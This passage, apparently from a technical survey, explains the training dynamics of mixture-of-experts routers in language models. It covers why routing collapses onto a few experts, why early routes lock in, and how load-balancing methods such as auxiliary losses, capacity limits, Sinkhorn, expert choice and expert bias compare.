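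*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) gives a guarantee for joint training on clustered data. The data form m round Gaussian clusters, each with its own linear rule. Each router row starts at a randomly chosen data point, and each expert starts as a least-squares fit to the points nearby. With on the order of m log m experts, training then reaches almost any chosen accuracy in a manageable number of steps. In the paper's experiments, randomly initialized experts did nearly as well, and runs with only about m experts usually failed when m was large.

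This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose linear experts failed, but the training objectives explain the difference. Candocia and colleagues fit the probability of the inputs as well as the outputs, which rewards their router for describing where the clusters are, even if the experts have learned nothing. A language model's router gets no such reward because it learns from errors in predicting the next token, so the results with nonlinear experts are more relevant to it.

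### How far this carries over to language models

| | Groups in the data | Experts that run | Order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Equally common, with perpendicular markers | 1 | Together, after a phase of near-random routing |
| Kawata and colleagues | Equally common, with clear markers | 1, later all with scores of at least zero | Experts, router, new experts |
| Liao and Kyrillidis | Overlapping regions of one cloud | All | Together |
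| Candocia and colleagues | Far apart | All | Together, with pre-fitted experts |
| A typical language model | Unknown and overlapping | k of N, such as 8 of 128 | Together, from random weights |

None of the theorems covers the last row. Overlap is probably the most serious gap. In the two-cluster example, if each cluster's center lies 10 standard deviations out along its own direction, the router sends practically every input to the right expert, even at time 10, when its rows have barely moved. If the centers lie only 1 standard deviation out, about 24% of inputs go to the wrong expert however long the router's rows grow. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) describes a related difficulty: if two experts make similar predictions on inputs that both process, changes in one can partly cancel changes in the other, which makes it hard to determine what each has learned.

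Many tokens also belong to no group. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, mixed Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts, chosen to be as separable as possible. A classifier they trained to identify the language from a single token was right only 79% of the time, because digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages. Routing every token by language gave worse predictions than learned routing. But a hand-built router that assigned only the more distinctive half of the tokens by language beat every learned router they tested, so even on unusually clean data, learned routing left some of the benefit of specialization unused. Dikkala and colleagues (2023) had earlier used synthetic data with known groups to study the benefit of a trainable router, but Falke and colleagues consider it unclear whether findings from synthetic data transfer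 to real language.

Candocia and colleagues' proof also needs the distance between clusters to grow with the number of experts. For 128 experts and 2,048 dimensions, the required distance is more than 500 standard deviations, before multiplying by a large constant. They believe this requirement is an artifact of the proof, and their own models often succeeded at a distance of 2. The number of experts the proof requires depends on the rarest group. If a group supplies one input in a thousand, the model would need thousands of experts to be sure that a router row starts near that group, so the theorem guarantees little for rare languages.

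Designers of language models usually also encourage routers to use experts evenly, which the theorems don't account for. Candocia and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use to a model with 16 experts. When the true clusters were equally common, strong penalties cut the share of successful runs from 100% to between 25% and 45%. When some clusters were more common than others, the share fell from 85% to the same range.

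The theorems support some expectations about language models. Prediction errors can be enough to teach experts to specialize, without labels for the groups. The experts need time to become different before the router commits, and Kawata and colleagues suggest that starting from models already trained on different domains could shorten this stage. Which expert gets which group depends on chance, so the assignments should differ between training runs, and some experts may end up redundant.

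These theorems are much less informative about which groups a router will find. In Chen's and Kawata's tasks, the input reveals the cluster, and a single expert can't handle all the clusters' rules. Chen and colleagues found that such conflicts between rules mattered when they trained image classifiers. On a standard set of images of ten kinds of object, a mixture did no better than a single network (95.3% accuracy against 95.5%). When the task was to tell whether a picture had been rotated, which looks different for a frog and a ship, the mixture was more accurate (92.6% against 88.2%). Languages are easy to recognize from the input, but a large expert may be able to handle several of them without conflict, so a router that mixed French and Spanish would be consistent with all of these theorems.

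## Why routing concentrates on a few experts

The two-cluster example ended well because each expert happened to lead on a different cluster. If one expert leads on both, the same growth gives it every token. An expert that receives more tokens trains more and so predicts better, the router raises its score, and it receives still more tokens. Li, Du and colleagues attribute collapse to this loop in a simple model of training in *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026). The loop can start even when no expert is better than the others. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues point out in *Robust Experts* (2025) that random initial weights and a random first batch favor some experts before the first update, and that an expert the router never selects may get no training.

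### The loop over eight updates

The numbers in this example are invented. Two experts each start with a loss of 4.00 on the same kind of token, and the router sends 52% of the tokens to expert 1 and 48% to expert 2. At each update, an expert's loss falls by 30% times its share, so an expert with half the tokens lowers its loss by 15%. The gap between the two router scores then grows by the difference between the losses, and the softmax turns the new gap into new shares.

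In the first update, expert 1's loss falls to 3.376 and expert 2's to 3.424. The difference of 0.048 raises the score gap from 0.080 to 0.128, which increases expert 1's share from 52.0% to 53.2%. This increase is small, but it can compound because the next update applies the same rule to the new shares.

| Updates | Loss of expert 1 | Loss of expert 2 | Expert 1's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
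| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.84 | 2.94 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.93 | 2.25 | 68% |
| 6 | 1.18 | 1.90 | 88% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 1.80 | 98% |

Expert 2 learns as well as expert 1. Its loss fell by 1.75 in the first four updates but by only 0.45 in the next four, because it received fewer and fewer tokens. If expert 2 had started with the 52%, their results would have been reversed.

The router in this example compares the two losses directly. A real router learns only from the experts that ran, which makes it even harder for expert 2 to regain tokens. Unlike the two-cluster example, this one has only one kind of token, so expert 2 has nothing to specialize in.

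### A sudden jump to uneven load

Nothing in the example pulls the scores back together. Real training usually has some such pull, since weight decay, for instance, shrinks the router's weights at every step. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, studied what happens when the loop and the pull compete. Each of two experts has a score r_i, and the router picks one at random with softmax probabilities computed from r_i/T, where a higher temperature T makes the probabilities more equal. After each pick, the scores change by

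$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\left(a\,\mathbf{1}[i \text{ chosen}] - \gamma r_i + b_i\right).$$

Here a is the reward for being chosen, γ is the rate at which scores decay, b_i is a constant push toward expert i (from skewed data, for example), and η is a small step size. For very small steps the randomness averages out, and the score gap y = r_1 − r_2 follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a \tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h, \qquad h = b_1 - b_2.$$

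The tanh term equals expert 1's load minus expert 2's. It drives the scores apart, and γy pulls them together. Near y = 0, tanh(y/2T) is about y/2T, so the scores drift apart if a/2T > γ, or a > 2γT. With h = 0, the router always returns to an even split below that threshold. Above it, the even split is unstable and there are two stable states, each favoring a different expert. With γ = T = 1, the threshold is 2. At a = 3 the stable split is 93% to 7%, and at a = 4 it is 98% to 2%.

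The constant push h adds hysteresis, which means that the router's state depends on its history as well as on its current settings. Above the threshold, both lopsided states survive as long as h stays between −H and H, where

$$H = 2\gamma T\left(\sinh q \cosh q - q\right), \qquad q = \operatorname{arcosh}\sqrt{\frac{a}{2\gamma T}}.$$

With a = 4 and γ = T = 1, H is about 1.07. If the router favors expert 2 and h slowly rises in favor of expert 1, expert 1's share grows from 2% to 15%, then jumps to 99% when h passes 1.07. The router then stays with expert 1 until h falls below −1.07. Kiselev simulated a router that sends out batches of tokens by this rule and found loops of about the predicted width.

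For N experts, the even split becomes unstable at a = NγT. With eight experts and γ = T = 1, the even split is stable up to a = 8, but Kiselev's equations already have another stable state at a = 6, in which one expert gets 98% of the tokens. A large enough disturbance could therefore push a balanced router into collapse, even though the router recovers from small ones.

In this model the reward for being chosen is the same whether the expert predicts well or badly. The model proves that softmax routing with positive feedback can collapse, but a and γ don't correspond to any setting of a language model, so the threshold can't be used to predict whether a particular language model will collapse. Kiselev also trained small models in which the router had to pick one expert per input. On a regression task with two regimes, when the push toward one expert was strong enough, the router sent that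 expert almost every input and the error rose. A weak balancing penalty barely changed this, but a stronger one restored the use of both experts. Picking a single expert also created states that were much harder to leave than the smooth equations imply.

### Why an abandoned expert is slow to return

Kiselev's model describes the load over many tokens, while Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, looked at the routing probabilities for a single input. Concentrating those probabilities on a few experts isn't always a fault, since the best output for a token may need only some of the experts. It becomes a problem when the experts or the data change and a neglected expert becomes useful.

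Take two experts, and let p be the neglected expert's probability. Let Δ measure how much the loss would fall if weight moved from the other expert to this one. The neglected expert supplies only a fraction p of the output, so the gradient on the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p). A change in the gap then changes the probability by another factor of p(1 − p), because the softmax is nearly flat close to zero. Together these give

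$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta.$$

At p = 0.5 the speed is 0.125Δ. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.0002Δ, roughly 640 times slower, even though the neglected expert's advantage is the same.

With more than two experts, a neglected expert can also gain from a change among the others. Write x for its probability, g_k for how fast the loss rises as expert k gets more weight, w_k for expert k's share of the weight outside the neglected expert j, and ḡ for the average of the other experts' g_k, weighted by w_k. Xu and colleagues showed that

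$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\,\Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{k \neq j} w_k^2\,(g_k - \bar g) \;+\; x\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq j} w_k^2\Bigr)(\bar g - g_j).$$

The last term, which contains the neglected expert's own advantage, shrinks along with x, but the sum before it does not. That sum is positive when the experts with the most weight are also the more harmful ones. The dominant expert's score then falls, and the weight it loses is spread across all the other experts, including the neglected one. For example, suppose two other experts hold 90% and 10% of the remaining weight, with g_k of 1 and 0. The sum is 0.072 however small x is, while the neglected expert's own term is only 0.0018 if its probability is 0.001 and its advantage is 1.

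Recovery time depends on which term dominates. If Γ stays roughly constant, the time to climb from a probability ε to a fixed threshold grows like log(1/ε). If Γ shrinks in proportion to x^α, the time grows like ε^(−α). With two experts, α = 1, because the sum is zero when there is only one other expert. The table gives the time to reach a probability of 5% in arbitrary units, so the useful comparison is down each column.

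| Starting probability | Constant Γ of 1 | Two experts, constant Δ of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 4.0 | 494 |
| 0.01% | 6.3 | 4,996 |

These formulas assume that every expert runs and contributes according to its probability, so they don't directly describe top-k routing, where only the selected experts run.

Xu and colleagues also let the experts learn. When all experts share one target and the loss is the squared error, every expert's probability ends above zero. This is because the error vanishes as the experts reach the target, and the router's gradient vanishes with it, so the router stops wherever it is. If the experts learn slowly compared with the router, the probabilities can become very concentrated before the router stops.

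To study recovery in a real network, the researchers trained six-layer transformers on news articles, using eight experts per layer, top-2 routing and no balancing. They suppressed one expert in a middle layer until its average probability was between 0.5% and 4%, then continued training for 1,024 steps. An expert counted as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two checks in a row, 64 steps apart. In a matched copy of each run, they took the gradients from one class of news for the router rows of the suppressed expert and its strongest competitor, and replaced both with their average, so that training on this class could no longer directly favor one expert over the other.

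Experts took 796 steps on average to recover in the ordinary runs, counting 1,024 for any expert that didn't recover, and 44 steps longer in the altered runs (95% interval 31 to 58). When each expert could take only a limited number of tokens, recovery took 811 steps in the ordinary runs and 59 steps longer in the altered runs. In both settings, the share of experts that recovered in time was 8.6 percentage points lower in the altered runs.

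The signal from a single class helps a suppressed expert return, but removing it delays recovery by only 6% to 7%, so other causes account for most of the recovery. The experiment had no control that removed an equally large but unrelated part of the gradient. The logarithmic and power-law times come from the equations and from simulations built to satisfy their assumptions, and the transformer runs don't test them.

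### Early choices that stay fixed

If neglected experts return slowly, the choices a router makes early in training should last. *Tricks for Training Sparse Translation Models* (Dua, Bhosale et al., 2021) reports this in models that translate from English into many languages. The models used BASE layers, which prevent any expert from dominating by giving each the same number of tokens. Even so, the mix of experts that handled French or Romanian hardly changed between 10,000 and 50,000 updates. When there were as many experts as languages, each language ended up with a different set of experts. Languages with little data then could not benefit from training on the larger ones, and the models overfit on them.

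Dua and colleagues' remedy had two parts. The first was to increase the share of small languages gradually during training. If a language makes up a fraction p of the data, temperature sampling draws it in proportion to p^(1/τ). With two languages at 99% and 1%, τ = 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and τ = 2 raises the smaller one to about 9%. Training started with a low τ and raised it over time, which they call heating. The router assigns the large languages to experts first, then learns to send small languages to experts that have already learned something useful. The second part was to train an ordinary dense model, then give each expert its own copy of the feed-forward weights, add a new router and let the copies diverge with further training.

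On a benchmark of 50 languages, they measured BLEU and the time each model needed to reach a fixed validation perplexity.

| Model | BLEU, languages with little data | BLEU, all languages | Training time (thousand minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10.7 | 22.5 | 596 |
| Dense, heating | 10.5 | 22.7 | 173 |
| BASE layers | 8.7 | 22.2 | 221 |
| BASE layers, heating | 9.3 | 22.4 | 151 |
| BASE layers, dense start and heating | 9.8 | 22.7 | 87 |

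The full remedy made the mixture train 2.5 times as fast and recovered about half of what the small languages had lost relative to the dense model. However, heating sped up the dense model even more, so much of the gain is unrelated to experts. The heated dense model also ties the best mixture on BLEU. On a character-based score that Dua, Bhosale and colleagues (2022) added in the published version, the mixture scored 53.0 and the dense model 50.3.

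Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found fixed routes in a language model with 32 experts per layer. In versions of the model saved 200 billion training tokens apart, fragments such as "ed" and "an" had almost the same preferred experts. The routes persisted even though, after 780 billion tokens, the team cut the share of computer code in the training data from 52% to 15% and switched from a mix of fill-in-the-gap tasks to ordinary next-token prediction. They attribute this to training, which pushes a token back to its usual expert because sending it to an unfamiliar one would make predictions much worse. They suspect that the routes form during the first steps of training, but could not check because their earliest saved version had already seen 200 billion tokens.

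Each expert could accept only a limited number of tokens at a time. The model had learned to spread tokens evenly on its pretraining data, but because of the lock-in, the loads were uneven on multilingual text and chat instructions. Many tokens late in a sequence were dropped because their expert was already full. Fine-tuning on conversations did not fix this. The chat model's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 4.69 on the first turn to 3.26 on the second, while a dense model's fell from 4.36 to 3.62. Xue and colleagues think dropped tokens probably explain the steeper fall.

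Later studies measured how early routing settles. *OLMoE* (2024) defines router saturation as the share of expert choices at a given point in training that match those of the finished model. With top-8 routing over 64 experts, random choices would match 12.5% of the time. *Ban&Pick* (2025) reports that about 60% of OLMoE's choices had settled after 1% of pretraining. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), saturation rose sharply within the first few thousand steps, and most layers passed 70% by the midpoint. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) reports early saturation in two more models. In OLMoE, a token's single best expert took longer to settle than its set of eight.

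In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a token's top expert was the same at two consecutive checkpoints 60% of the time after a tenth of training, and over 95% of the time by the end. Small changes can add up over many checkpoints, so 95% agreement between consecutive checkpoints does not mean 95% agreement with the final model.

The router seems to settle before the experts do. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that changes in router weights died down fastest during training and changes in expert weights slowest. This is the reverse of the order in Kawata and colleagues' proof, where the router settles only after the experts have become different. *Ban&Pick* describes a trade-off in which training becomes more stable but the router settles before the experts are mature. The stability helps because an expert whose tokens keep changing has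 no consistent job to learn.

It is less clear whether fixed routes themselves do harm. Jha and colleagues repeated training data many times and found that mixtures overfit after about 4 repetitions, compared with about 8 for dense models of the same active size. They suspected that fixed routes were giving each expert the same small slice of data repeatedly, and routes did become more stable with repetition. But dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced the overfitting without working through the router. They concluded that the main cause was probably what each expert had learned from its slice.

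### What collapse costs

A layer whose router always picks the same k experts is in effect a dense layer with those k experts, so collapse loses roughly what the extra experts would have contributed. In Shazeer and colleagues' main experiment, a 256-expert layer that collapsed onto four experts would have had about 26% higher perplexity.

Kiselev built this condition into an experiment on handwritten digits by giving each of two experts a layer only four numbers wide. Accuracy fell when one expert received most of the images. Kiselev notes that if the experts were wide enough, one could solve the whole task and collapse would hardly affect accuracy.

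Pavlitska and colleagues saw something similar in networks that classify small photographs into 100 categories. They replaced part of a standard network with a mixture of experts and added a common balancing loss, but most images still went to very few experts. A single expert, run on every image, was as accurate as the whole mixture. A different balancing loss spread the images across more experts. After that, no single expert could match the mixture, but the mixtures did not clearly beat the original network. One advantage of the collapsed mixtures was that, after training on deliberately distorted images, some of their individual experts resisted such attacks better than the full mixture did.

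Average scores can also hide losses on rare kinds of data. In Dua and colleagues' 50-language comparison, which studied locked routes rather than collapse, plain BASE layers trailed the dense model by only 0.3 BLEU overall but by 2.0 on languages with little data. A validation set made mostly of common text would show almost none of that larger loss.

Collapse also wastes hardware, even when the predictions are fine. Idle experts still take up memory, and if each expert sits on its own chip, the layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. If a layer has eight experts and top-1 routing sends 65% of the tokens to one of them, that expert's chip has 5.2 times as much work as it would under an even load.

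## Methods for keeping the load balanced

Designers balance the load partly so that every expert gets trained. They also do it because large models spread a layer's experts over several processors, called expert parallelism, and an overloaded processor keeps the others waiting.

A method can shorten the wait for a busy expert without giving idle experts anything to learn from, for example by copying the busy expert onto a second processor. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), a paper on an early model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, points out that work can be balanced across processors without being strictly balanced across experts, and that pushing too hard for balance among experts makes the model worse.

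The same small example works for several of the methods. Four experts use top-1 routing, and over one batch their loads are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The router's softmax values for them, averaged over the batch, are 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. To measure imbalance, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, defined the maximum violation, which compares the busiest expert with an even share:

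$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i \text{load}_i - \text{even load}}{\text{even load}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.25}{0.25} = 1.8.$$

Expert 1 therefore has 2.8 times its even share. The measure depends only on the busiest expert's load, so loads of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would also score 1.8, even though no expert would be idle. If one processor holds experts 1 and 4 and another holds experts 2 and 3, the processors' loads are 0.7 and 0.3, and the violation between processors is only 0.4.

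### The load-balancing loss

The standard method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

Here f_i is the share of the batch's assignments that go to expert i (its load, under top-1 routing), P_i is expert i's average softmax value, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

| Expert | Load f | Average softmax value P | f × P |
|---|---|---|---|
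| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.415, and multiplying by 4 gives 1.66. If all loads and averages were 0.25, the result would be 1.

Training can't act on the loads directly, so it treats them as constants and changes only the softmax values. For one token with softmax values p_i, in a batch of T tokens, the gradient of the penalty (before multiplying by α) is

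$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_j}\Bigl(N\sum_i f_i P_i\Bigr) = \frac{N}{T}\, p_j\Bigl(f_j - \sum_i f_i p_i\Bigr).$$

The score of expert j falls if its load is above the average in the brackets and rises if its load is below it. For a token whose softmax values equal the batch averages, that average is 0.415. Without the factor N/T, the gradients for the four experts are 0.143, −0.054, −0.047 and −0.042. Expert 4 has the lowest load but gets the smallest increase in its score, because its softmax value is the lowest.

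If the router is certain about a token and gives expert 1 a softmax value of 1, the bracket becomes 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and the penalty doesn't move that token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also describes circumstances in which the loss fails to push the router toward balance. The value of the loss doesn't reliably measure the loads either. If all four averages were 0.25, the loss would be 1 whatever the loads were.

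The penalty does not depend on how well an expert predicts, so α has to be large enough to spread the tokens but small enough not to overwhelm the prediction loss. Fedus and colleagues tried values from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01. Wang and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0, and found that low values led to collapse and high values noticeably hurt predictions, so they compromised on 0.001. But in Li and colleagues' runs, 0.01 and 0.0001 did about equally well in models with up to 512 experts per layer, so the setting may matter less than the first two searches suggest.

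Some balancing losses penalize something other than uneven load across experts. *DeepSeekMoE* adds a loss of the same form for groups of experts that share a processor. With the two processors above, this loss would be 2 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 1.08, so it would have little effect even though the load across experts is far from even. Candocia and colleagues tested a penalty that measures only how far the average softmax values are from uniform. It is 0.18 in the example, and it would be zero for uniform averages even if one expert received every token. Without this penalty, their router could leave surplus experts almost unused, and the researchers could remove them after training. With the penalty, there were no surplus experts to remove.

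### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

A loss acts slowly, and a single batch can still overload a processor. A capacity limit prevents this by capping the number of tokens that each expert accepts:

$$\text{capacity} = \left\lceil \text{capacity factor} \times \frac{kT}{N} \right\rceil.$$

With 1,000 tokens, four experts, top-1 routing and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process at most 313 tokens. In the example, the router assigns 700 tokens to expert 1, so 387 of them don't fit. A factor of 2 would leave out 200, and fitting them all would take a factor of 2.8. Some systems send the extra tokens to the next-best expert with room. Others drop them, so those tokens skip the layer with their hidden states unchanged. Dropping limits the load on the processor that holds expert 1, but expert 4 still gets no tokens to train on.

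A capacity factor of 2 is common, but Li and colleagues point out that it leaves at least half of the reserved capacity empty and doesn't always prevent overflow. They compared it with dropless routing, which processes unequal groups of tokens without a cap, and found a small but consistent gain from dropping no tokens.

Falke and colleagues found greater harm from dropped tokens in their eight-language tests. Without a cap, the best models balanced loads over many sequences, which left the experts free to specialize. With a strict cap, the models that balanced most strongly within small groups of tokens did best, because only they avoided heavy dropping. The damage from dropping outweighed the gains from specialization. The chat version of *OpenMoE* suggests that dropping can also do harm after training.

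### Assigning a whole batch at once

Another approach is to consider all tokens in a batch together. In this example, the router scores expert 1 highest for all four tokens, and each of the two experts has room for two.

| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 | Top-1 routing | Balanced assignment | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
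| C | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | none |

Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, proposed balanced assignment, which looks for the highest total score among all assignments that give every expert the same number of tokens:

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{a(t),\,t} \quad \text{with exactly } T/N \text{ tokens assigned to each expert.}$$

Moving tokens A and C would lower the total score most, so they stay with expert 1, and B and D go to expert 2. The total score falls from 8.5 to 7.3. The method balances the loads exactly without a penalty or new settings, but it is slow. According to *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), the auction algorithm that finds the assignment must run on an ordinary CPU, where it becomes a bottleneck in models with many routed layers.

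That paper instead uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts from a table of e^score for every token and expert. It rescales each token's row to add up to 1, then each expert's column to add up to its even share, and repeats until both nearly hold. Each token then goes to the expert with the largest number in its row. Because the algorithm only multiplies whole rows and columns, its result has the form

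$$\Pi_{t,i} = u_t\, e^{s_{i,t}}\, v_i,$$

so token t goes to the expert with the highest value of s_{i,t} + ln v_i. In effect, the algorithm finds one number per expert to add to the scores. In the table, adding about 1.42 to expert 2's scores gives the same assignment as the exact method. In general the loads come out only roughly even, because the algorithm balances the fractional values in the table and not the final choices. Training takes 1% to 3% longer than with unbalanced top-1 routing.

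Expert-choice routing reverses the selection, so each expert takes the kT/N tokens with the highest scores for it. Every expert gets the same number of tokens, but a token may get several experts or none. In the table, expert 2 takes B and C, which leaves D without an expert. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes both outcomes as common. Uneven assignment isn't necessarily a fault, since some tokens may need more computation than others.

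The more serious problem is that later tokens can affect how the layer treats earlier ones. If D's score for expert 2 were higher than C's, expert 2 would take D and leave C. At C the token to predict is D, so the routing of C can reveal something about the answer. Wang and colleagues showed that with K of N experts per token on average, the assignments in one layer can carry more than

$$K \log_2 \frac{1-R}{R} \text{ bits per token}, \qquad R = \frac{K}{N}.$$

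For 2 of 16 experts, this is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

They also looked for the leak in training, using a model with 2 billion parameters and varying how many tokens each expert chose from. With groups of 512 tokens, a quarter of a sequence, the loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. Shuffling tokens between groups, which makes a neighbor's identity harder to infer, mostly removed the drop. A model can't use information about the next token when it generates text, because that token doesn't exist yet.

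The problem doesn't arise in models that may see the whole text at once. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a version of T5 that uses expert choice in the encoder and top-k routing in the decoder. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies expert choice to models that do not write strictly from left to right. Li explains that in models that do write from left to right, neither balanced assignment nor expert choice replaced top-k routing, because both fit poorly with producing one token at a time.

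### Expert bias

Sinkhorn routing solves for a correction to each expert's score in every batch. Expert bias instead keeps a running correction and adjusts it slightly after each batch. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes this adjustment as a single-shot update. Wang and colleagues introduced expert bias, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use in a model with 671 billion parameters.

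DeepSeek-V3 passes each router score through the sigmoid function, which turns it into a number a_i between 0 and 1 without reference to the other experts. The router chooses the k experts with the highest values of a_i + b_i, where b_i is the expert's bias. The routing weights use a_i alone:

$$K = \text{top-}k\,(a_i + b_i), \qquad g_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_{j \in K} a_j}, \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\text{average load} - \text{load}_i).$$

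The bias changes which experts run but not the weight given to each chosen expert's output, and it adds no gradient to training. The update uses the loads of past batches because using information from the current sequence would leak information about future tokens, as happens in expert choice routing.

The third column of this table shows the result of one round on the four-expert example, with all biases starting at 0 and an update rate u of 0.001. The last column uses a variant that scales each step by the expert's relative distance from an even load.

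| Expert | Load | New bias, fixed step | New bias, proportional step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.001 | −0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.001 | +0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +0.001 | +0.0006 |
| 4 | 0 | +0.001 | +0.0010 |

Because the step is fixed, expert 2, whose load is close to even, gets the same increase as expert 4, which is idle. A token with values of 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.55 for expert 2 would switch to expert 2 after about 25 rounds, since each round closes the gap by only 0.002.

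Wang and colleagues compared expert bias with a load-balancing loss in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Using expert bias instead of the loss lowered perplexity by less than 1%, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one. It reduced the maximum violation, measured on about 70 million tokens of validation text, much more, from 0.72 to 0.04 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the larger one. With an update rate of 0.0001 the biases adjusted too slowly early in training, and with 0.01 they fluctuated late in training. Making bias updates proportional to the imbalance gave slightly more even loads but did not improve predictions.

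*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), which describes a model of brain scans, reports that the original bias-update rule did not keep loads even. The fix was to use proportional steps, subtract the average bias from every expert's bias, and cap the size of each bias. Subtracting the average stops the biases from drifting without changing the routing. Falke and colleagues found that the update rate is a poor control for how strictly to balance, because loads were equally even over a range of rates and the method quickly stopped working outside that range.

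The evidence on whether expert bias beats the loss is also mixed. Falke and colleagues tested the loss, balanced assignment, Sinkhorn routing and expert bias in the same small model, and found that the choice among them mattered little compared with the balancing scope, the set of tokens over which a method counts loads. They suggest that the bias looked better in DeepSeek's comparison because the two methods had different scopes. In a 2026 comparison of models with 10.3 billion parameters, the bias did worse than the loss, averaging 0.6431 on seven benchmarks against 0.6625. The bias also did worse in a smaller pair of models, which the researchers suspect was because of their small batches.

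### Training experts for imperfect routing

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) argues that even loads don't make the experts equally good. A router trained to balance the load will sometimes pick its second or third choice of expert, so those experts should be competent too. Their method keeps top-k routing and the load-balancing loss but changes how much each prediction error counts.

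For each expert, the method adds up the losses ℓ_t of the tokens the expert handled, multiplied by its routing weight and by the size of its output. It smooths the result over time into a running value m_i and uses that to set a weight μ_i for each expert:

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t g_{i,t}\,\lVert E_i(h_t)\rVert\,\ell_t, \qquad \mu_i \leftarrow \operatorname{softmax}_i(\mu_i + \eta\, m_i), \qquad L = \sum_i \mu_i\, \ell_i.$$

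The full loss sums this over all layers. Experts with high losses get larger weights, so errors on their tokens count for more.

In the model with 10.3 billion parameters, the method raised the benchmark average from 0.6625 to 0.6767. In a model with 746 million, it raised the average from 0.5403 to 0.5523 with the balancing loss and to 0.5448 without it, so it seems to work best alongside balancing. The spread of losses between experts fell by 8.6%, while the average loss hardly changed. To imitate bad routing, Teng and colleagues sent each token to experts in the middle of the router's ranking. The loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249 under ordinary training and from 3.182 to 7.071 under the method. The increase was 4.3% smaller with the method, but the loss still more than doubled.

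The best settings of η were 0.001 and 0.01. With those values, a difference of 1 between two experts' smoothed losses changes their relative weights by only about 0.1% or 1%. Unless the differences were much larger, the weights μ_i were almost equal, and some of the improvement may come from another part of the formula, such as counting tokens with large outputs more heavily.

### What large models use, and how uneven they remain

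Recent models often combine several methods. DeepSeek-V3 picks 8 of 256 experts using expert bias, with an update rate of 0.001 that drops to 0 for the last 500 billion of its 14.8 trillion training tokens. It also uses a load-balancing loss, with a coefficient of 0.0001, to discourage extreme imbalance within any single sequence. DeepSeek-AI reports that the loads stayed even enough to avoid dropping any tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), a study of training costs, uses a similar combination, with a sequence-level coefficient of 0.001 and a small penalty that keeps router scores from growing too large. According to Li, the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B balances load over the whole batch rather than within each sequence.

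Even loads over the training data don't guarantee even loads on a particular task. In *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on mathematical questions and answers, with each layer's 32 experts split evenly across eight processors. The busiest expert took up to 20% of the work, compared with an even share of about 3%. The busiest processor, which was not the one holding the busiest expert, took 30% to 35%, compared with an even share of 12.5%, which is a maximum violation of 1.4 to 1.8. These are the highest values across the model's 24 layers, so a typical layer is less uneven.

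Uneven load can slow a model considerably. *ISER-MoE* (2026) times one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which picks 6 of 384 experts for each token, on eight processors. The layer took about 513 + 1,051R microseconds, where R is the busiest processor's load divided by the average load. That is 1,564 microseconds when the loads are even and 2,090, about a third longer, when the busiest processor has 50% more than the average.

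### Balancing the processors instead

Nguyen and colleagues argue that this kind of imbalance is natural once experts have specialized, and that forcing even loads then could damage what the model has learned. They propose leaving the router unchanged and redistributing the computation instead.

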